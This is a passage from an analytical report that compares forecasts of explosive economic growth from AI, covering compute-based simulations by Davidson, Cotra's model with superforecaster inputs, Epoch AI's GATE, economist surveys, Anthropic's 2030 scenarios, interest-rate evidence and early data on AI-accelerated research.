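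He gave transformative AI within four years about a 1 per cent chance because there were too few chips. He estimated that all the world's AI chips in 2023 could run about 10 million workers if the software were as efficient as the brain, compared with a human workforce of about 3 billion. A new chip factory also takes around three years to build. He gave a much higher probability to the years just after the four-year period, and 2029 was the most likely year in his forecast. He had revised the forecast slightly after criticism, because he decided the original gave too little chance to transformative AI before 2030.

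### Even odds, and figures since 2025

Erdil and Besiroglu's "about even" is the only figure here that covers both AI's arrival and its effect on growth but has no published calculation behind it. They warn against high confidence in it because it requires economic models to work far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

They differ from Davidson's 2021 report mainly about when AI will arrive. Davidson gave explosive growth a 60 per cent chance if sufficiently capable AI is developed in time, which is within their range of 33 to 66 per cent for a world where AI can do nearly all human work. If that chance is 60 per cent, an overall probability of 50 per cent requires an 83 per cent chance that the AI arrives in time. Davidson's report used 45 per cent, but his later simulations give a figure close to 83 per cent.

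Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill in 2025 and Tadepalli in 2026 gave probabilities on the narrower question of whether AI progress would accelerate, with no deadline and no threshold for economic growth. Bayesian Investor forecast explosive growth by 2040 but gave no probability.

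## Which assumptions move the estimates most?

The probability of explosive growth this century is roughly the chance that AI able to do all human work arrives in time, multiplied by the chance that growth then passes 30 per cent a year. Davidson's 2021 lower bound of 10 per cent comes from multiplying a 30 per cent chance of such AI by a one-third chance that explosive growth follows. In his 2023 simulations, 89 per cent of runs reach full automation by 2100. Using that figure as the chance of such AI raises the result to about 30 per cent.

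The table gives the product, in per cent, for other combinations. The columns show the chance that explosive growth follows once the AI exists.

| Chance that AI arrives in time, per cent | 10 per cent | One third | 60 per cent | 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 27 |
| 60 | 6 | 20 | 36 | 54 |
| 89 | 9 | 30 | 53 | 80 |

Because the chance of arrival is already 89 per cent, raising it to 100 would lift the product only from 30 per cent to 33, whereas changing the second probability can take it anywhere from 9 to 80 per cent. For anyone who accepts Davidson's simulations, when AI arrives therefore matters less than what AI workers will cost, how research responds to them and which bottlenecks remain.

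Assumptions about when AI arrives matter more for earlier deadlines. When Davidson reran his simulations with a median training requirement about 100,000 times lower, the share reaching full automation by 2043 rose from about 50 to nearly 80 per cent. If full automation has a one-in-three chance of leading to explosive growth, this raises the chance of explosive growth by 2043 from 17 to about 26 per cent, ignoring any delay between the AI and its effect. The same change adds at most three percentage points to the chance of explosive growth by 2100.

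Both probabilities depend on how much research yields. If it yields little, AI arrives later and growth is also slower afterwards. Someone who raises the first because AI now looks easier to build should probably raise the second a little too, so changing only the first understates the effect.

### What moves the date of full automation

Davidson ranks his model's inputs by their effect on the speed of takeoff. For dates, he gives only the effects of separate changes, and changing the training requirement has the largest effect.

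| Change in assumption | Full automation comes earlier by |
|---|---|
| Median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36 | 10 years |
| AI speeds up research and output before it can do everything | about 6 years |
| Longer thinking makes up for a smaller training run | about 5 years |
| Software improves faster than Davidson's cautious rate | 2 to 5 years |
| Spending on the largest run grows faster than Cotra assumed | about 2 years |

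These effects start from different scenarios, so they cannot be added together. The requirement also ranks first partly because forecasters disagree about it by many factors of ten, while few disagree that much about spending. Each tenfold reduction in the requirement brings full automation forward by only about two years, no more than the effect of the spending assumption.

The lower requirement changes the late dates far more than the early ones, as the percentiles in Davidson's Open Philanthropy report show.

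| Share of simulations that have reached full automation, per cent | Main run | "Aggressive" run with the lower requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2030 | 2027 |
| 20 | 2033 | 2029 |
| 50 | 2043 | 2034 |
| 80 | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90 | 2100 or later | 2055 |

Changing the compute requirement moves the earliest tenth of simulations by about three years and the 80th percentile by 26 years. A low requirement mostly removes the cases in which developers run out of money and chips before they reach full automation. Davidson thinks that avoiding full automation until after 2060 probably takes both a high requirement and a narrow gap between AI that can do a fifth of tasks and AI that can do all of them. A narrow gap matters because it delays AI's help with research.

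The percentiles also depend on how Davidson drew the inputs. For nearly all of them he chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, and took half the draws from each side of the best guess. No draw can fall outside that range, which makes extreme results too rare. He also suspects that he correlated the inputs too strongly, which would make extreme results too common, and nobody knows which error is larger.

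### What moves the speed of takeoff

To test what affects takeoff speed most, Davidson moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The table lists the seven most important inputs, in the order he gives.

| Input | What makes takeoff faster |
|---|---|
| Training requirement | A lower requirement |
| Gap between AI that can do 20 and 100 per cent of tasks | A narrower gap |
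| Penalty for doing more research at the same time | A smaller penalty |
| Returns to software research | Higher returns |
| Ease of automating AI research compared with other work | AI research being easier |
| Bottlenecks from research tasks that AI cannot yet do | Weaker bottlenecks |
| How far longer thinking can replace training | More replacement |

The training requirement moves the estimates most, for two reasons. First, it limits the gap, which cannot be a factor of ten billion in effective compute if the requirement is only a factor of a million away. Second, it determines how many chips developers can still move into training. If the requirement is low, the largest training run uses a small share of the world's AI chips when takeoff begins, so developers can cross much of the gap just by raising that share. In the aggressive run, the median takeoff takes 1.7 years instead of 2.9.

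The returns to chip research are missing from the list, although they account for most of the feedback in Davidson and colleagues' condition for hyperbolic growth. This is probably because the condition describes the long run, whereas takeoff lasts a few years and larger budgets for chip research take most of a decade to have their full effect. An assumption can therefore have little effect on how quickly AI becomes capable and still determine how the economy grows afterwards.

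Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, calls this ranking the result of a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Testing one input at a time doesn't show what happens when several are wrong together. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* illustrate this problem with a simpler version of the model, which divides the gap, in factors of ten, by the number of factors of ten that effective compute gains each year.

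| Case | Gap, factors of ten | Gain per year, factors of ten | Takeoff, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |

Changing only the gap in the median case to its conservative value gives a takeoff of about six years, and changing only the growth rate to its conservative value gives seven. Changing both gives 16 years, a result that testing one assumption at a time would miss.

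Davidson's labels can also mislead, because "aggressive" means a faster takeoff rather than an earlier date. A narrow gap counts as aggressive even though it delays full automation for any given requirement.

### Cotra's model with other forecasters' inputs

Another way to test a model is to keep its equations and replace its inputs with other people's forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and some of its questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar and the institute, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090.

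| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar (2025 for Cotra, 2024 for the superforecasters) | 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run (same years) | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Years for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for software to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

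The slow growth in spending accounts for more of the delay than any other input, followed by the slower fall in the price of compute. After 15 years at these rates, spending grows 64-fold in Cotra's version and 3.4-fold in the superforecasters', while compute per dollar grows 64-fold and 13-fold respectively. With their lower starting points included, the superforecasters' largest run has about 15,000 times less compute than Cotra's. Their faster software progress offsets a factor of 4 to 34 of that gap.

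The tournament's forecasts differ from Cotra's partly because its questions covered different quantities. Participants forecast the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. They also forecast progress in image-recognition software, which Cotra expected to be faster than progress in AI that can do everything. On spending, many participants estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra worked out what companies would pay for a system that could transform the economy.

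Later evidence favours neither set of starting values. The superforecasters' price and spending imply a largest training run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and Cotra's imply 3.8 × 10^27 in 2025. Epoch AI's largest published estimate as of September 2025 was about 5 × 10^26, which is 20 times the superforecasters' figure, partly because of the later date, and about an eighth of Cotra's. Compute in the largest run has recently grown about fivefold a year, compared with 1.3-fold on the superforecasters' figures and 1.7-fold on Cotra's. Growth could slow a great deal over the decades both forecasts cover, but it would have to slow sooner and further to match the superforecasters' forecast.

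The chance that the necessary compute becomes affordable by 2100 is about 78 per cent with Cotra's inputs and 60 per cent with the superforecasters'. If the chance that explosive growth follows is one third, switching to the superforecasters' inputs lowers the combined probability from 26 to 20 per cent. The ends of the superforecasters' range put the chance of affordability between 31 and 71 per cent, so the chance of arrival is less certain than one might think from Davidson's 89 per cent. The tournament had no question on the training requirement, so all these calculations use Cotra's estimate of it.

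The superforecasters did not accept the model either. With their inputs, it gives about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. But when asked directly, they gave a median of 13 per cent for AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy as much by then, and 3.75 per cent for growth above 15 per cent a year. If fast growth requires such AI, these forecasts imply a 29 per cent chance (3.75/13) that the AI leads to fast growth. Davidson's estimate is similar, at one third, though his growth threshold is twice as high. Most of the superforecasters' disagreement with the compute-based models is therefore about when AI arrives. The calculation is rough, because it divides one group median by another. The answers were also inconsistent, since the median for the same growth by 2100 was 3 per cent, lower than for 2070.

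### Simulated growth in GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model calculates investment and growth together, so it can show how growth changes as AI takes over tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the default settings growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, and passes 30 per cent a year when AI can do between 50 and 70 per cent. They conclude that large accelerations happen more easily than they had expected, as they had thought bottlenecks would hold growth back for longer.

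They then turned on three of GATE's optional obstacles at once: a planner who undervalues research, a 50 per cent chance that AI never automates more than 30 per cent of tasks, and displaced workers who never work again.

| Result | Default | With obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Growth when AI can do 30 per cent of tasks | above 20 per cent a year | not reported |
| Growth when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks | not reported | 12 per cent a year |
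| Growth first passes 30 per cent a year | at 50 to 70 per cent of tasks | around full automation |
| AI investment in 2025, share of world output | 24 per cent | about 15 per cent (first two obstacles only) |

The third obstacle lowers the ceiling that human tasks place on output. At GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, unlimited machine labour on 40 per cent of tasks multiplies effective labour by up to 3.7 if displaced workers move to other tasks, but by only 2.2 if they do not.

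Potlogea and Ho also tried a lower elasticity of substitution. They report that a large acceleration usually still occurs even with much stricter bottlenecks, but they don't give growth rates. They give no results for a higher training requirement or steeper adjustment costs. A higher training requirement would mainly delay automation. In the earlier worked example, raising it a thousandfold adds about two and a half years if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and more than nine years at the slowest growth rates.

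Adjustment costs are already high in GATE's default version. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 125 times what the world spent on compute in 2024. If the existing stock of chips were worth one year of spending at the 2024 level and all the new money went on chips, GATE's price formula implies that the stock would only slightly more than triple. Nearly all of the $25 trillion would go to the extra cost of expanding so quickly. The planner still invests this much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and AI could take over most of their work.

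No such investment took place. Undervaluing research barely changes the figure for 2025, and adding uncertainty still leaves about $16 trillion. Potlogea and Ho mention possible explanations, including expected regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, the unknown cost of robots and reluctance to believe in drastic change, but cannot tell which matters most. They lean towards thinking the world invests too little in AI, but admit that investors may know something the model omits.

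That mismatch especially weakens the finding about partial automation, because growth at a given level of automation depends on how many AI workers the economy has built, and the planner builds them far faster than any real economy has. GATE also assumes that firms use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They contrast their results with the view of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American output over ten years.

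A surge at 30 per cent automation would also be short unless automation continued. At that point, effective labour can reach at most 2.5 times its original level, which allows five years of growth at 20 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.3, the value in Jones and Tonetti's March draft, the limit is lower and allows less than three years.

The result for full automation is much more robust, since explosive growth still occurs with all three obstacles combined. It is also less surprising, because the economy can invest in AI workers in GATE, as in the models that Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed. Potlogea and Ho's evidence therefore adds more support for the claim that full automation would transform growth than for the claim that partial automation would do so soon. They think a probability of explosive growth this century below 1 per cent would be as hard to defend as one above 99 per cent.

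### Changing the equations

All these tests vary numbers inside one set of equations. The *GATE* paper warns that trying a range of values can address uncertainty about a model's parameters but cannot fully address simplifications in its structure. The next table shows the results when modellers answer the same question with different equations.

| Question | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
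| When does past growth, extended, pass 30 per cent a year? | Median of 2043 (Roodman's equation) | Median of 2093 (Davidson's draws from past changes) |
| How much work must AI do everywhere for hyperbolic growth? | 13 per cent, if AI also improves chips and software | 65 per cent, if it does not |
| What happens to growth after full automation? | It tends to level off (GATE) | It is often hyperbolic (GATE with research on all technology) |
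| How much more can the economy produce with a thousand times as many workers and the same capital? | At most 4 to 6 times as much (Davidson, 2023) | About 126 times (Erdil and Besiroglu) |

The first row is the clearest comparison because both models draw on the historical record of world output. Changing the equation moves the median by 50 years. Cutting the training requirement 100,000-fold in Davidson's 2023 model moves its median by 10 years. Replacing Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' inputs moves her median by 40 years.

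In the last row, the models differ about what abundant labour can do without more equipment. Davidson assumes that AI does only mental work and that some tasks always need machinery. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited mental work raises output about fourfold if capital and technology stay fixed; his summary puts the limit at about sixfold. Going from 100 billion to a trillion AI workers might therefore fall far short of doubling output. A fourfold gain averages 32 per cent a year if it takes five years and 15 per cent if it takes ten, so lasting explosive growth in his model depends on how fast the economy can build ordinary equipment. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an AI worker replaces a whole person and output keeps rising with the number of workers, though less than in proportion. Equipment matters far less there because workers alone can raise output a hundredfold.

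Such choices mostly affect the second probability in the product, the chance of explosive growth after full automation, which matters most for 2100. Suppose a forecaster considers two kinds of model, one that puts this chance at 90 per cent and another that puts it at 10 per cent. With an 89 per cent chance of full automation, weighting them equally gives an overall probability of 45 per cent. Moving ten percentage points of weight from one kind to the other changes the result by about seven points.

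Davidson's 2021 weighting of growth theories and Barnett's later median date both allow for model error, but each is a single judgement rather than a distribution over rival models. Epoch AI has called for a public collection of models of AI and the economy and regular comparisons of their forecasts with events, both of which such a distribution would need.

The comparison would still need care, because a model can be wrong about one quantity and fairly accurate about another. GATE's $25 trillion figure is strong evidence against its assumption of an all-knowing planner, but weak evidence about how output would respond if AI could do half of all work.

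## Do surveys, markets and the data so far fit the estimates?

Economists in a large 2026 survey expect far slower growth than the compute-based models produce, even when they assume that AI surpasses people at most work. Long-term interest rates were also too low in 2023 for investors to have been confident of explosive growth. Productivity statistics show little effect from AI so far, but the models predict little effect at today's level of automation.

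### Forecasts for a world with very capable AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average. They forecast American GDP growth first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

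In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Automated researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the slow one 39 per cent. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth, in per cent.

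| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI specialists | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

So the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 per cent a year almost two decades after AI has surpassed people at most work. Asked what growth rate had a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded in 2045–49 in the rapid scenario, the median economist said 7 per cent and the median AI specialist 9.3 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, put the chance of explosive growth this century at 33 to 66 per cent if AI can do nearly all human work. Their forecast extends 50 years further, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

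The survey does not show how unlikely respondents consider growth of 30 per cent. Karger and colleagues capped forecasts at 10 per cent a year when they pooled them, although some AI specialists had forecast much more.

Respondents disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that published estimates vary because AI researchers expect AI that can do almost any intellectual task, while most economists do not. That may be true of published estimates, but it cannot explain the disagreement in the rapid scenario, in which all respondents assumed very capable AI.

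Economists most often justified their forecasts by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The comparison with earlier technologies is a good reason to expect little effect from AI by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, because none of those technologies could install itself or train its own users.

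The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. It includes only 121 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted, and the economists in it were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and region made little difference. A more basic problem is that nobody, including the people who build compute-based models, has a record of forecasting growth in an economy where machines can do most work.

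### Low and high estimates from economists

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, according to Karger and colleagues. That comes to about 0.7 per cent over a decade. He uses growth accounting, which multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. For example, if AI cut costs by 14 per cent on work worth 5 per cent of output, productivity would rise by 0.7 per cent.

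This method estimates a one-time gain in the level of productivity, which the forecaster then spreads over the years of adoption. It has no equation for research, so it leaves out any effect AI could have on the pace of new technology. The inputs also describe AI that exists or is close to existing. Acemoglu argues that most of the tasks such AI could affect are worth little or cannot yet be automated reliably. His estimate may be right for the next few years and still not apply to AI that could replace researchers.

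Different inputs can give a much higher result. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year from the tasks that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could do with extra software. They consider these gains temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

Anton Korinek, sometimes with Donghyun Suh, has published much higher scenarios for an economy in which AI matches people at most work. Karger and colleagues report that productivity growth in these scenarios could exceed 18 per cent a year, still well short of 30 per cent, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

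### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek now leads research on the economics of transformative AI at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three possible paths for the American economy in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They assign no probabilities to the paths and say these are not predictions.

The model divides work into tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can help with, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces the worker.

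| Result or assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with or by AI, per cent | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Productivity gain on those tasks, per cent | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker, per cent | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| GDP above the path without AI, per cent | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth, per cent a year | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Unemployment, per cent | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

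The 15 per cent growth in the extreme scenario comes almost entirely from AI spreading through office and professional work. Faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, because research effort in this model grows only in line with GDP and four years is too short for much of the benefit to arrive. Korinek and colleagues note that their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation and therefore cannot produce a singularity.

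Without that feedback, growth of 15 per cent could not last. The model automates only cognitive occupations, which employ about 62 per cent of workers. Unlimited machine labour in those occupations would multiply effective labour about sevenfold, according to the ceiling formula for tasks that stay human. That is enough for 14 years of growth at 15 per cent, or about seven years at 30 per cent.

The extreme scenario also requires people to change how they work very quickly. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14 per cent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. Reaching 30 per cent by 2030 would take a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. The economy would also have to add capital quickly. If the supply of capital responds less readily to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 per cent above the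 path without AI, rather than 32 per cent.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see these numbers. Its co-founder Jack Clark presented the extreme scenario, with American GDP of $44.4 trillion, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank. Financial Express reported that AI does almost all knowledge work in that scenario. In the technical report, AI could do about 80 per cent of cognitive work by 2030 but does slightly less than half of it. Clark told NPR that he expects AI to become very capable but to enter the economy more slowly than people think (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026).

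Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. When Korinek and colleagues ran the answers through their model, the median result was 5.3 per cent growth in 2030. Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth and got an answer of 2.4 per cent. The samples differed, but the gap suggests that people who expect capable AI do not necessarily expect the growth that a model derives from it.

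### What interest rates imply

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, infer that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected AI to cause very fast growth, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Rates would also be high if investors expected AI to cause human extinction, because they would see no point in saving for a future they didn't expect to have.

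In the standard theory,

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth rate of consumption

where θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 per cent a year and θ is one, certain growth of 2 per cent implies a real rate of about 3 per cent, and certain growth of 30 per cent implies about 31 per cent.

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument as a forum post in 2023. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (January 2025) still said that markets did not expect such AI for some time.

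Low interest rates are much stronger evidence against near-certainty of explosive growth than against a moderate probability of it. Suppose investors think there is a chance p that AI causes explosive growth or extinction before a 30-year bond matures. The repayment would be worth almost nothing to them in either case, because they would be very rich or dead. The bond's price then falls by at most the fraction p, which raises its yearly yield as follows.

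| Chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years, per cent | Largest rise in the 30-year real rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 2.3 |
| 90 | 7.7 |

A rise of 0.4 points would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central-bank policy. Davidson's 2021 estimate of 30 per cent covered the whole period to 2100, so his probability for the next 30 years was lower. Low rates are therefore compatible with his estimate, but hard to reconcile with investors being confident that explosive growth will come within a few decades.

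Marginal Revolution disputes even this weaker inference, arguing that the effect on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of the goods people already buy, an extra dollar becomes less valuable to them. But if it brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save more to afford them, which would push interest rates down.

Expected growth also affects saving differently if only some people benefit. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would be without AI, while capital income is 81 per cent higher. Workers who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to save, and their saving would partly offset borrowing by people who expect to become richer.

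### Has AI research started to accelerate?

Some of the effects the models predict should appear at AI companies before they reach the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent. AI progress would accelerate on fixed compute only if each point raised it by 15 per cent.

The 15 per cent comes from two estimates. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, and the returns to software research are about 1, which means that doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency. Progress therefore accelerates only if an AI that is 4.5 points better at least doubles research effort.

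Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points. Research productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over that period to meet the condition. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high. The next table shows what different reported gains imply. A value above 1 in the last column means that progress accelerates.

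| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point, per cent | Strength of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of a METR survey of technical workers) | 2 | 0.14 |
| 2-fold (high end of the same survey) | 4 | 0.28 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's engineers) | 9 | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | 15 | 1 |

The conclusion depends on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they cite another estimate that it grows tenfold. If so, and if research inputs have only tripled each year, the returns to research are 2.1 instead of 1. A gain of about 7 per cent per point would then be enough, and the fourfold gain would exceed the threshold. But research inputs may also have grown faster, which would lower the returns.

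AI's part in research is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that the share of its research compute used for running coding AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. At Anthropic, each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures measure activity, and more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. The 100-fold rise may also have started from a very small share.

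AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on tasks such as making a program run faster, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems. In August 2025 the median AI expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

Even if AI research did accelerate, the rest of the economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that raise output. AI could become far better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at messier work. The acceleration might also be brief. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed.

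### Why research "led" by AI is not the automation share

For several reasons, a company's report that AI "leads" a quarter of its research would not show that the automation share (f) is 25 per cent. A share of 25 per cent would be about twice the 13 per cent at which growth becomes hyperbolic in Davidson and colleagues' model.

AI can lead a project while people choose its goal, check its results and decide what to do next. In Davidson and colleagues' model, f is AI's share of what the company pays for research work, so f is much less than a quarter if people do the expensive parts. A company that spends $1 billion on researchers' salaries and $100 million on running AI agents has an f of about 9 per cent, however many projects the agents lead. Companies do not publish these figures, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending on AI agents for research.

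The 13 per cent threshold also applies only if AI does that share of the work in every sector. For software research alone, the threshold is about 100 per cent.

### Adoption, investment and productivity

AI use is still limited in the economy as a whole. According to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite, 18 per cent of American firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Even these figures overstate how much work AI does, because those firms use it for few tasks.

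Korinek and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 per cent of tasks gives a rough test of the hyperbolic models. If AI did that share in every sector, Davidson and colleagues' condition would imply that an economy growing by 3 per cent a year would eventually grow by 3.3 per cent. Much of today's AI use helps workers instead of replacing them, so the true effect should be smaller. The lack of a visible acceleration is therefore consistent with the model.

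Measured productivity has changed little. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. These forecasts are much closer to Anthropic's modest scenario than to the other two. But the three scenarios barely differ before 2028, so current data cannot show which one the economy is following.

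Labour market evidence is also hard to interpret. Karger and colleagues cite an American study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 per cent relative to others in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI.

Investment has changed much more. The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, compared with 1.6-fold on Davidson's assumptions. This supports earlier dates for full automation if the estimated training requirement is right. It doesn't show that the economic feedback loop has started, because AI companies fund most of their spending with money from outside investors.

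Investment may also meet local resistance. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of it.

Forecasts of very early automation are the easiest to compare with current growth. In Davidson's simulations, world growth is typically about 3 per cent ten years before full automation and 9 per cent five years before. If full automation came in 2043, his median date, growth would still be ordinary in the early 2030s. If it came in 2032, growth should reach about 9 per cent in 2027, nearly three times the 3.1 per cent that the International Monetary Fund forecasts for 2026. The simulations leave out slow adoption, which could delay that rise even if AI became capable on schedule.
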